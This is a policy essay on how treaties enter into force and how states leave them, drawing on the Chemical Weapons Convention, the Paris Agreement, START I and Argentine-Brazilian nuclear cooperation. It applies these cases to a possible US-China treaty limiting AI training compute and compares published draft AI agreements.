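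Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention and drafted a resolution of approval with 33 conditions. Supporters accepted 28 of them and forced separate votes on the other five. Two of those five would have made American membership depend on other states, according to *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* (Leklem, 1997). One required China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every state sponsor of terrorism to ratify first. The other required the president to certify that Russia had ratified, had given up all chemical weapons activity and was complying with an earlier agreement to destroy its stocks.

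Senators who wanted to wait had some evidence for their position. Jon Kyl of Arizona said in the debate that he had voted for START II because its supporters told him Russia would not ratify until the United States did (Congressional Record, 1997). Fifteen months after the Senate's vote, Russia still had not ratified it. Kyl added that nine of the 14 countries suspected of having chemical weapons had not even signed the convention. Another senator wanted assurance about Russia because it had the world's largest chemical weapons stockpile (Congressional Record, 1997).

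The deadline gave supporters their best argument. In a letter reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997), Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, reminded colleagues that the convention would take effect "with or without the United States". The Jamestown Foundation noted at the time that states that missed the date would have no part in the convention's governing bodies and could not supply inspectors. Their chemical companies would also face trade restrictions. The Congressional Record also includes a warning that American conditions might encourage other governments to attach unacceptable conditions of their own.

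The Senate struck out all five disputed conditions and approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The condition that named North Korea would have kept the United States out ever since, because North Korea has still not joined. The condition on Russia would have made the United States miss the deadline. Russia's Duma voted on 25 April to postpone ratification, citing economic difficulties (RFE/RL, 1997), and Russia did not ratify until 5 November (Clinton, 1997, *Statement on Russian Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). American ratification may have helped, but Moscow also wanted a say in the new organisation and foreign money to destroy its weapons.

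The United States deposited its instrument of ratification for the Chemical Weapons Convention with the UN Secretary-General on 25 April 1997. China deposited its own the same day, according to *la République populaire de Chine*, a membership record kept by the OPCW, the body that carries out the convention. The two countries entered the Paris Agreement jointly nearly twenty years later, but there is no known agreement between them to deposit together in 1997. Leklem lists China among the states that followed the United States before the convention took effect.

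The approaching start of the Chemical Weapons Convention explains why the United States and China joined on the same day at least as well as coordination between them does. SIPRI (1997), the Swedish peace research institute, counted 74 ratifications by 15 April, and the convention took effect two weeks later with 87 members. Of the 13 states that joined in between, six deposited their ratifications on Friday 25 April and six on Monday 28 April, the last two working days before the convention took effect. The Friday group was the United States, China, Kenya, Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Equatorial Guinea.

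China may still have been waiting for the Senate. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Standing Committee decided to ratify in 1996, so Beijing had approval for about four months and acted on it within a day of the vote in Washington. If Beijing was waiting, the Senate's first disputed condition would have left each government waiting for the other.

President Clinton won the Senate's approval partly by writing to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw if member countries used the convention's articles on assistance and trade to spread chemical weapons. His administration also agreed to fold the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted. The 28 accepted conditions also limited inspections. Disarmament Diplomacy reports that inspectors may not send samples collected in the United States to laboratories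 abroad, and that the government must get a criminal search warrant before a short-notice inspection if the site's owner refuses consent. Inspecting privately owned data centres under an AI treaty would raise the same constitutional issue, and each extra protection for American companies would give Beijing grounds to ask for an equivalent one.

### Joining the Paris Agreement together

The United States and China coordinated their entry into the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord that followed Kyoto. On 3 September 2016, in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping gave UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon their countries' formal instruments for joining. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress had voted to ratify that same day. To take effect, the agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions, and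 these two accounted for about 38%. It took effect on 4 November, four days before the American presidential election.

Obama joined the Paris climate accord by executive agreement, without asking the Senate. He could do this because each country set its own emissions target and had no legal duty to meet it. To keep the targets non-binding, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets in the last hours of the Paris conference. The United States and China could therefore join on the same terms, which Kyoto had not allowed, but only because the accord required little of either.

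No party could give notice of withdrawal during the Paris Agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave and would immediately stop carrying out its target. He gave formal notice on the first permitted day, 4 November 2019, and the country left a year later. President Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later, on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

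China stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States left. No clause made its membership depend on America's, and Beijing had little reason to leave, since it could choose its own target and its companies were selling solar panels, batteries and electric cars to the world. If a treaty capped AI training, staying in after the United States left could be dangerous. Beijing would probably give notice as soon as Washington did, but it would still have had less time to prepare than Washington.

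### Protecting the side that stays

Negotiators could reduce the danger of a one-sided exit by lengthening the notice period, automatically releasing the other side from its obligations, or writing the ceiling into national law.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long notice | The other side has time to prepare | A complying state must wait longer to get out if the treaty stops protecting it |
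| Automatic release | Neither side stays bound alone | One withdrawal ends restraint in both countries |
| Implementing legislation | National limits outlast withdrawal until lawmakers repeal them | The country may restrain its own developers alone |
| A law against withdrawal by the president alone | Congress gets a say before the United States leaves | The president may ignore it, and the courts may not intervene |

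Suppose that a laboratory needs nine months to prepare a training run far above the ceiling, and that one government has its laboratories prepare secretly before it gives notice. If the rival starts preparing only when notice is given, a three-month notice period leaves it six months behind when the ceiling ends, while a twelve-month period gives it time to finish. But the longer period also delays a government that wants to leave for a good reason, such as strong but unproven suspicion of cheating. A separate, faster procedure for violations would help, though a government could abuse it by making a false accusation to leave early. A notice period also protects the rival only if the departing government keeps obeying the treaty until the period ends. The United States legally remained in the Paris Agreement for more than three years after Trump said it would stop carrying out its target.

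Automatic release would end the ceiling for China on the day it ended for the United States. In Gan's game, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a race 1.0 and an unanswered breakout 3.2. If both countries are released together, leaving leads to a race and is worth less than staying. If the rival stays bound for longer, leaving is worth more than staying when the chance of completing a breakout in that time exceeds 68%. Automatic release therefore removes the advantage of leaving first, but it would not deter a president who thought the treaty harmful whatever China did. It would also let one American election end restraint in China, and perhaps in other countries whose limits depended on those of the United States and China.

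Implementing legislation could preserve some restraint after a withdrawal. Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, eighteen months after the United States joined. The law makes it a crime to make or possess chemical weapons, and it would stay in force if a president left the convention. Repealing it would take a new act of Congress, which usually requires 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A similar law for an AI ceiling would go too far if China left, because only American developers would then be under the limit. Congress could provide that the law lapses once the president certifies that the ceiling no longer binds China. This would give the president a way out of the law as well as the treaty, although a false certificate would be easier to expose if inspectors were still reporting from Chinese data centres.

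Congress has also tried to restrict withdrawal directly. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but nobody has tested that law in court. A milder law, passed in 2019, required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to make unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and its lawyers later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A similar restriction on leaving an AI treaty would give Beijing some evidence that Congress supported the treaty, but Beijing would be unwise to rely on the restriction to prevent withdrawal.

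A Chinese statute would protect Washington less, because the party leadership could easily have it repealed. Rules that developers had followed for several years might reassure Washington more. By then officials would have registered the large data centres, companies would have planned around the ceiling, and a reversal would require visible changes at many sites. Those changes could give Washington some warning if inspectors were still there to see them.

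## Entry linked to other agreements and taken in stages

With a joint date of entry, both governments take on the treaty's whole risk at once. They can reduce that risk by exchanging smaller commitments first, or by linking entry to another agreement that gives a reluctant state something it wants. In the early 1990s the United States, Russia and Ukraine combined both methods to bring START I into force. Argentina and Brazil relied mainly on small steps, taken over about nine years.

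### Why small steps help and where they fail

Thomas Schelling explained the logic of acting in stages in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who have each promised a large gift to charity if the other gives too may both be afraid to pay first. If they divide the gifts into small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum.

Suppose two rivals have ten weapons each, and scrapping one leaves its owner worse off by 1 and the other side better off by 1.5. If the first rival scraps all ten and the second scraps none, the first loses 10. If they take turns scrapping one at a time, the first can lose only 1 before it notices that the second hasn't responded and stops. Each completed round leaves both 0.5 better off, so from the fourth round on, the first would be ahead overall if the second stopped responding.

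The temptation to stop is strongest near the end. In the last round, the second rival saves 1 by keeping its weapon and loses nothing, because no rounds remain. The first can foresee this and keep its own tenth weapon. That makes the ninth round the last, and the same reasoning can undo the whole exchange. Both rivals have reason to finish the exchange if cheating would make the second lose something worth more than 1 after the final round, such as trade or aid.

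Small steps can also reveal intentions, but only if a government that plans to cheat would find them hard to take. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is sincere, and that a sincere government would complete every step. If an insincere government had a 50% chance of dropping out at each step, three completed steps should raise Washington's estimate to 89%. But a patient government that plans to cheat will take any step if it loses less by doing so than it expects to gain at the end. If the chance of dropping out at each step were only 10%, the same three steps should raise the estimate to just 58%.

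Splitting a deal into stages fails when one stage matters more than all the others combined. If nine of ten weapons were obsolete and the tenth could destroy the rival's arsenal, nine successful rounds would do little to make giving up the tenth safe. With AI, the decisive step might be stopping the largest training run or opening the data centre that holds the newest model to inspectors. Negotiators could start with a high ceiling on the size of training runs and lower it gradually, but a government that secretly made one very large run might still gain more than it had given up in all the earlier stages combined.

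### Russia's condition for START I

START I, signed in July 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic warheads each. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later and left its strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine, reports that about 1,900 of the warheads were in Ukraine, considerably more than Britain, France and China had combined.

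The United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. It made the four former Soviet republics parties to START I and committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as states without nuclear weapons, "in the shortest possible time". The US State Department's *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol* (1992) delays START I's entry into force until the final exchange of ratifications, so any of the five countries could delay it.

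The protocol set no deadline for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia's parliament applied some pressure on 4 November 1992, when it approved START I but barred the government from exchanging ratifications until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had met their Lisbon obligations, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1996). Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, leaving Ukraine as the only one of the three that had not joined.

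Russia's condition also gave Ukraine bargaining power. Washington wanted START I in force so that it could move on to START II, and now neither could take effect until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pifer suspects that American officials themselves led Ukraine to demand more by talking to Kyiv about little except nuclear weapons for two years.

Ukraine's bargaining position was weaker than it looked. Soon after independence, its officials spent a day asking the officers who ran the missiles what keeping them would involve. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire by the end of the decade. Ukraine had no test site, and replacing the Soviet nuclear infrastructure would cost billions of dollars. The government never publicised this review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position. According to both the Russian and Ukrainian governments,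 Ukraine also could not fire the missiles alone, because a launch needed orders from Moscow and Kyiv.

Russia and Ukraine first tried to settle the matter without the Americans. In September 1993 Presidents Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk announced a deal at Massandra, in Crimea. Russia would take the warheads and return their uranium as reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost immediately. Critics in Kyiv thought Kravchuk had given up too much, and the two sides quarrelled over whether Ukraine had agreed to hand over "all" the weapons.

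### Ukraine's price

The Rada, Ukraine's parliament, approved START I on 18 November 1993 with conditions that contradicted the Lisbon Protocol. It rejected the duty to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly and claimed that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36% of its launchers and 42% of its warheads. It also asserted ownership of the weapons and demanded security guarantees, money, and compensation for the short-range warheads that Russia had removed in 1992. Washington thought Ukraine was backing out. But a former Ukrainian diplomat later observed that the resolution also set out what the other governments would have to offer.

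Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed a settlement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. It met most of the Rada's demands, though some only in part.

| What Ukraine wanted | What it received |
|---|---|
| Payment for the uranium in its strategic warheads | Russian reactor fuel, delivered as the warheads left |
| Payment for the short-range warheads removed in 1992 | Relief on $400–520 million of energy debt, first promised in a private letter |
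| Help with the cost of destroying missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million from the United States |
| Proof that Russia would not reuse the warheads | Ukrainian monitors at the dismantling |
| Security guarantees | Political assurances without legal force |

The nuclear fuel promised to Ukraine was a side payment, a benefit given to a state for joining a treaty but outside the treaty's terms. The negotiators arranged for it to be delivered in stages. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, roughly a tenth of its strategic total, and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. If either had stopped, the other could have stopped too, with most of the warheads still in Ukraine. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to begin, so the United States advanced it $60 million from a separate uranium contract.

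Three weeks later the Rada approved START I again, this time by 260 votes to 3 and without the conditions. The first 60 warheads left in March. In November the Rada voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons, and Moscow rejected it. American officials proposed that Ukraine attach a diplomatic note stating that it was joining as a state without nuclear weapons. The negotiators agreed on the wording only hours before the leaders met.

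In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Kravchuk's successor, Leonid Kuchma, handed over Ukraine's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He then signed a memorandum of security assurances with Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major. Finally, the five START I countries exchanged their ratifications. Russia had been waiting for Ukraine to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it completed START I, and Ukraine had been waiting for the assurances before it joined, so the countries took all three steps at a single ceremony. The last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996.

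### The Budapest assurances and Russia's attacks

In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, but they did not promise to defend Ukraine. They had to seek help for it from the UN Security Council only if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

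American officials had deliberately kept the promises weak. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker would agree only to repeat commitments the United States had already made elsewhere, and in July 1993 Washington rejected a Ukrainian proposal for a treaty on security guarantees, which would have needed the Senate's consent. Negotiators used the English word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested the kind of protection that NATO allies had. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so the Americans stated for the record that the weaker meaning applied, and the other two delegations confirmed it.

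Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and when Ukraine asked for the promised consultations that March, Russia did not attend. It then backed a war in eastern Ukraine and invaded the whole country in February 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent large quantities of weapons, but they did not fight, and the memorandum did not oblige them to.

Russia carried out the staged parts of the bargain by taking the warheads, supplying the fuel and writing off debt. Its promise to respect Ukraine's borders was open-ended, and by 2014 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Yeltsin's government took the early steps and Vladimir Putin's broke the promise, so the breach does not show that Russia planned to cheat in 1994. The change of government suggests a further limit on staged deals, because a government's compliance in the early stages is poor evidence of how its successors will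 behave.

The arms limits between Washington and Moscow lasted longer. Jacobson and Bradley (2014), in *Expert*, reported Pifer's view that the conflict over Ukraine should not affect cooperation under New START. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, both countries were still complying with the treaty and notifying each other of launcher movements after the 2022 invasion. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States and Russia could each answer a violation in kind, which Ukraine could not do after giving up its nuclear weapons.

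Ukraine's decision to give up the warheads is easier to defend than the terms it accepted. To keep them, it would have needed to gain independent control of ageing weapons and then replace them, while the United States and Russia both tried to stop it. Western governments would probably have withheld the aid and partnerships that followed the settlement. But under the settlement, Ukraine exchanged something it could never recover for a promise that Russia could break at any time. Beijing would make a similar exchange if it let inspectors destroy its advanced chips in return for an American pledge never to restore export controls. A pause in training is safer to trade because developers can resume, although they cannot recover the lost time.

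### Argentina and Brazil before the treaties

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both enriching uranium at plants closed to international inspectors. They were competitors rather than enemies, and had last fought in the 1820s. In *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, the Argentine ambassador Carasales (1995) maintains that neither country had ever started a weapons programme. At the time, Argentina had some reason to wonder whether Brazil had one. In September 1985 its ambassador protested after newspapers quoted Brazil's army minister as favouring a bomb, and in August 1986 the *Folha de São Paulo* revealed shafts in the Amazon that Brazil had reportedly dug for a nuclear test.

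Argentina started with a large request, for mutual inspections with Brazil. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, based on documents from both countries, shows that Argentina raised the idea with Brazil's foreign minister in May 1985 and proposed it again when Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney first met that November. Brazil offered a working group instead. A month before the meeting, a Brazilian air force plane had flown twice over Pilcaniyeu, Argentina's secretive enrichment plant.

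Sarney then visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987 at Alfonsín's invitation. That September Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium, and only then announced it publicly. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian enrichment plant at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney visited an Argentine reprocessing site at Ezeiza that November. The working group became a permanent committee that met every 120 days.

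The visits showed each government that the other was willing to open its most sensitive buildings, without permanently obliging either to do so. They were not inspections, and Carasales notes that the documents the two governments signed before 1989 avoided words such as "inspection" and "control". The visits were limited as evidence, because a government hiding a second plant could have offered them too. But they gave the two foreign ministries something to build on when mutual inspection was still politically impossible in Brazil.

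The next presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, went further. In September 1990 Collor publicly sealed one of the shafts and renounced all nuclear explosions, including the "peaceful" ones that both countries had wanted to keep legal. That November he and Menem agreed on a common system for tracking nuclear material. On 18 July 1991 they signed a treaty in Guadalajara that banned nuclear weapons in both countries and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

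Neither Argentina nor Brazil wanted inspectors who answered to its old rival, but both could accept ABACC, a joint agency with its own staff. Other governments still had doubts, because two countries that inspect only each other could agree to hide something. On 13 December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore signed an agreement that opened all nuclear activities in both countries to the IAEA as well. The agreement's duties closely matched those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both countries had long refused to join because they thought it unfair to states without nuclear weapons.

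### The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The two countries could now settle their place in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. It opened for signature in 1967 with an unusual clause on entry into force. Under Article 28, the treaty would bind a state only after

- every eligible state in the region had ratified it,
- outside countries with territories in the region had ratified one of its protocols,
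- all the nuclear powers had ratified another, and
- the members had concluded inspection agreements with the IAEA.

A state could waive these requirements for itself when it ratified, and was then bound by the treaty without having to wait for the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* records that the treaty entered into force on 25 April 1969, after 11 states had ratified and used the waiver. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver. The dates below come from Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

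| Country | Ratified | Bound from |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 29 January 1968 | 30 May 1994 |
| Chile | 9 October 1974 | 18 January 1994 |
| Argentina | 18 January 1994 | 18 January 1994 |
| Cuba | 23 October 2002 | 23 October 2002 |

For 26 years, Brazil had ratified a ban on nuclear weapons that did not bind it. Its condition for being bound was a mutual accession condition of the strictest kind, and Brazil could answer complaints by pointing out that Argentina and Cuba had not ratified at all. If Brazil had never dropped the condition, Cuba could have kept the treaty from binding Brazil until 2002, when, according to NTI, the treaty came into full force across the region.

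Argentina, Brazil and Chile first asked for changes to the inspection rules in the Treaty of Tlatelolco because they thought the rules would expose commercial secrets. The members agreed to the changes unanimously in August 1992. Under the amended text, published by the treaty's regional agency (OPANAL, *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, 2002), the IAEA carries out any special inspection. Argentina and Chile accepted the treaty with immediate effect on the same day in January 1994, and Brazil waived its conditions four months later.

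Argentina accepted Tlatelolco before Brazil did. It also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty first, in February 1995, while Brazil joined in September 1998. Going first was safe because the Guadalajara treaty already bound Brazil to the same ban. Once the rivals had a working agreement of their own, they no longer needed to join the larger treaties together.

An AI treaty could include the same kind of waiver. Other countries could waive the requirement that everyone join first and begin inspections among themselves at once, while the United States and China would not be bound until both had joined. This would avoid the test ban's main defect, which is that one absent state can keep willing ones from bringing inspections into force. It would not push the United States or China to join sooner, and Brazil's example suggests that a state can use such a condition to avoid being bound for decades.

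### What the United States and China could copy

The United States and China could make side payments fairly easily. Their AI talks are part of a trade negotiation, so either could offer lower tariffs or easier access to its market. The chips that China most wants would help it train the models under negotiation, whereas the reactor fuel Ukraine received did not help it rebuild its missiles. Ukraine was also under pressure to make a deal because its arsenal was wearing out. A government that expects its AI to become more valuable each year has less reason to accept today's offer.

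Inspection before entry is harder. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent of ABACC, and their incident channel is at best comparable to the working group that Brazil offered in 1985. They could copy some of the steps that followed, such as telling each other about a dangerous new capability before announcing it. A presidential tour would reveal less at a data centre than at an enrichment plant, because visitors cannot see what the chips are computing. Argentina and Brazil also had nuclear industries at a roughly similar level, so neither exposed much more than the other by admitting visitors, whereas American laboratories would have more technical secrets to lose than Chinese ones.

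Changes of government helped in South America, though less than the usual account suggests. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and had less need to defer to the armed forces. But researchers at the London School of Economics trace the two countries' cooperation to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the military ruled both. Menem and Collor both came from opposition parties and continued the cooperation, which is perhaps more encouraging than how it started. American elections could bring in a president who wants a treaty or one who wants to leave it. China's leadership changes rarely, so negotiators can't plan on a new government in Beijing.

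The largest difference between these cases and a US-China AI treaty is that the treaty would have no outside sponsor. The United States paid for part of the settlement with Ukraine, drafted most of its text and threatened Kyiv with isolation if it refused. On the two evenings before the signing in Moscow, Clinton had to persuade first Kravchuk and then Yeltsin not to reopen the deal. In South America the pressure was milder. Carasales thinks American export restrictions had some influence but were not decisive, and that Menem found difficult steps easier because he knew Washington would welcome them.

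No government has that kind of influence over both the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use, and the Netherlands supplies machines that every advanced chipmaker needs, but Beijing would not accept either as neutral. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Dutch already restrict sales to China at Washington's urging. An international body could fill the IAEA's role and give each side's declarations some credibility, but it could not pay either country to join or punish it for staying out.

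Staged entry also takes time. Thirty months passed between the Lisbon Protocol and the ceremony in Budapest, and just over six years between Argentina's first proposal for mutual inspections and the treaty that created them. In Gan's main example, the complying country's response window becomes too short to support an agreement 19 months into a pause. Washington and Beijing would therefore need to complete most of the slow steps, such as visits, declarations and trial inspections, before any ceiling took effect. Until then, neither would have to stop training larger models, so even if the early steps succeeded, the technology could be more dangerous by the time the two governments limited it.

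## What draft AI agreements say about American and Chinese entry

Researchers outside government have drafted detailed AI agreements, but the two fullest texts leave out a clause setting when they enter into force, which joint entry depends on. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of these texts in November 2025. Its 15 articles ban large training runs, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later.

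Several duties nevertheless run from the date the agreement enters into force. Each member would have 120 days from then to list every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Developers could train a new model with up to 10²⁴ operations, but could use only 10²³ to further train a model that already existed on that date.

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that does not say when it enters into force does so once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. If the United States and China negotiated an AI treaty alone, this default would bind them only together. If thirty governments negotiated it, any one of them could block it, much as any of the 44 required states can block the test ban treaty. If the drafters instead set a threshold of twenty ratifications from any states, the United States could be bound without China.

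In practice, the agreement could hardly operate without both countries. Its executive council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. If the United States joined alone, there would be no Chinese inspectors to approve them, so on a literal reading American developers could not train even medium-sized models.

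The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hosts a separate text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and also has no clause on entry into force, but it distributes power very differently. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Ten of the 15 make a quorum, so the council could work without either the United States or China.

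| | MIRI agreement | Draft accompanying the book |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts to bind | No clause | No clause |
| Who approves a short-notice inspection | The United States and China, by consensus | A majority of the 15-member council |
| Who can amend the text | The United States and China, by consensus | All members, if none objects |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months |
| What a departing state must do with its AI chips | Hand over or disable all large clusters | The same |

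In 2023, before either text appeared, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a global cap on the computing used to develop an AI system.

### If the other power stays out, cheats or leaves

Under a mutual accession condition, both countries would stay as they were if China refused to join, but under either draft, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or chipmaking machines. If they had credible evidence that China was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. In Gan's game, the condition works because refusing leads back to a race worth 1.0 to each side. The penalties in these drafts are meant to make refusing worth less than that.

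This approach might get a small country to join. It is much less likely to work on the United States or China when the other has already joined, because neither can easily threaten a nuclear power's data centres. The country that had joined would then be bound by the ceiling while its rival raced, which is the outcome Vance feared.

Members that suspect cheating can demand an explanation, which the accused government must give within five days. They can also request a short-notice inspection. In the MIRI agreement, the council must approve these inspections by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The council also appears to need consensus to find that a member has broken the agreement. The veto matters more at a suspected secret site, where a breakout would be most likely, than at declared data centres, where inspectors would always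 be present.

Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, eight votes out of 15 could send inspectors into either country, and neither could veto the decision. The US Senate limited chemical weapons inspections in 1997 and would probably object to letting a foreign majority order inspections of American laboratories. In both texts, the accused government also has to approve the individual inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

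Neither draft lets a government restart its own training if its rival cheats. The government could invoke the general law of treaties, which normally means three months' notice, or withdraw. The drafts therefore give up the threat to restart that Gan's model relies on. Scher and colleagues have a reason to give it up, because they think a race to superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe whoever won. Some other punishment then has to deter cheating. Both drafts let a single member take "protective actions", including military ones, which the council reviews afterwards.

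Other members promise not to treat a measured attack of this kind as aggression or to retaliate for it. Read literally, this promise would commit China in advance not to retaliate for a justified American strike on a Chinese data centre, and would commit the United States to the same restraint if China struck an American one. It is hard to imagine either government ratifying that promise, or keeping it if it did.

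On paper, withdrawal carries heavy obligations. A state that leaves must give a year's notice and use that year to help the other parties confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous systems. It must also send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines abroad, to recipients the council approves, or permanently disable them. This requirement applies even to a government that leaves because its rival has cheated, so that government would lose the hardware it needed to respond.

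Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing this would be difficult, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that negotiators could add physical safeguards. Each power could install switches that permanently shut down the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. The switches would make withdrawal much less attractive, but they would also let either government disable the other's data centres in an unrelated dispute.

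The MIRI agreement does not release China if the United States leaves. If twenty other countries had joined by then and the council still had only its original two members, China would be the only member left. Because the council amends the agreement by consensus, China could then change it for everyone on its own. American negotiators and the other twenty governments would want to close that gap.

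### Chips for China, and a path in stages

The MIRI agreement would benefit China by ending most American controls on selling it AI chips once both countries had joined, because chip sales between members have a presumption of approval. China would have to install the chips at monitored sites. Each sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so the United States could keep blocking them. Scher and colleagues explain that the rule is stricter for machines because chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, while a country that built up its own factories and then withdrew could make chips for a long time. The council could also limit annual world chip production, which would help preserve the response window.

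By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more computing than the ceiling allows, and existing models would remain in use. American companies would therefore keep their stronger models, and Chinese developers could not lawfully train new ones to match them. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both may be right at different times, with the lead in models surviving at first and the lead in chips shrinking as sales resumed.

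An appendix describes how governments might reach the agreement in stages. The presidents would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two countries would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems and data centres once a year, and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate the ceiling and test ways to verify it only after taking these steps. The incident channel announced in September 2026 belongs near the beginning of this sequence.

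The stages have no dates, and neither side has to pass a test before the next one begins. The appendix gives no rule for what would happen if China disclosed its data centres and the United States did not. It presents the stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, so it may be unfair to expect such a rule. But Ukraine and Russia's exchange of warheads for reactor fuel depended on one.

Delay would also weaken a fixed ceiling on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if the early stages took three years, developers could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. The negotiators would have to lower the ceiling by the same factor to keep its original effect, and clusters small enough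 to escape monitoring would become more dangerous.

Just after entry, each government would also be observing the ceiling well before it could be confident that the other was. The institute's timetable would have authorities find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days to exceed the ceiling and a cluster of 100 about 117, so inspectors would be only slightly ahead of a cheat even if they kept to the schedule. The smallest covered clusters could take two years to find, although the agreement requires members to declare them within 120 days. The institute therefore wants governments to start tracking chips before the agreement takes effect.

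### Plan A and conditions based on danger

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, the scenario behind Gan's example, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan slows progress without banning it. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries within a wider deal among the major powers, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. According to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, the deal would let each country take the time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

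Plan A relies on physical arrangements to keep both countries in the agreement. Each would install devices in the other's data centres to enforce pauses in training, and each would keep its newest computers on territory the other could reach. A government that broke the deal would risk losing the computers it needed to benefit from breaking it. This threat is more believable than a threat to strike an adversary's heartland, but the arrangement could tempt a government to seize or destroy the other's computers first in a crisis.

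Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, says that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be at audited sites. If China had the equivalent of two million H100s, the other 1.5% would be 30,000. That would be a disaster under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which 30,000 chips could reach in under ten hours. The same hidden chips would matter less under Plan A, because a secret project would have to overtake monitored projects that were still advancing with far more computing power.

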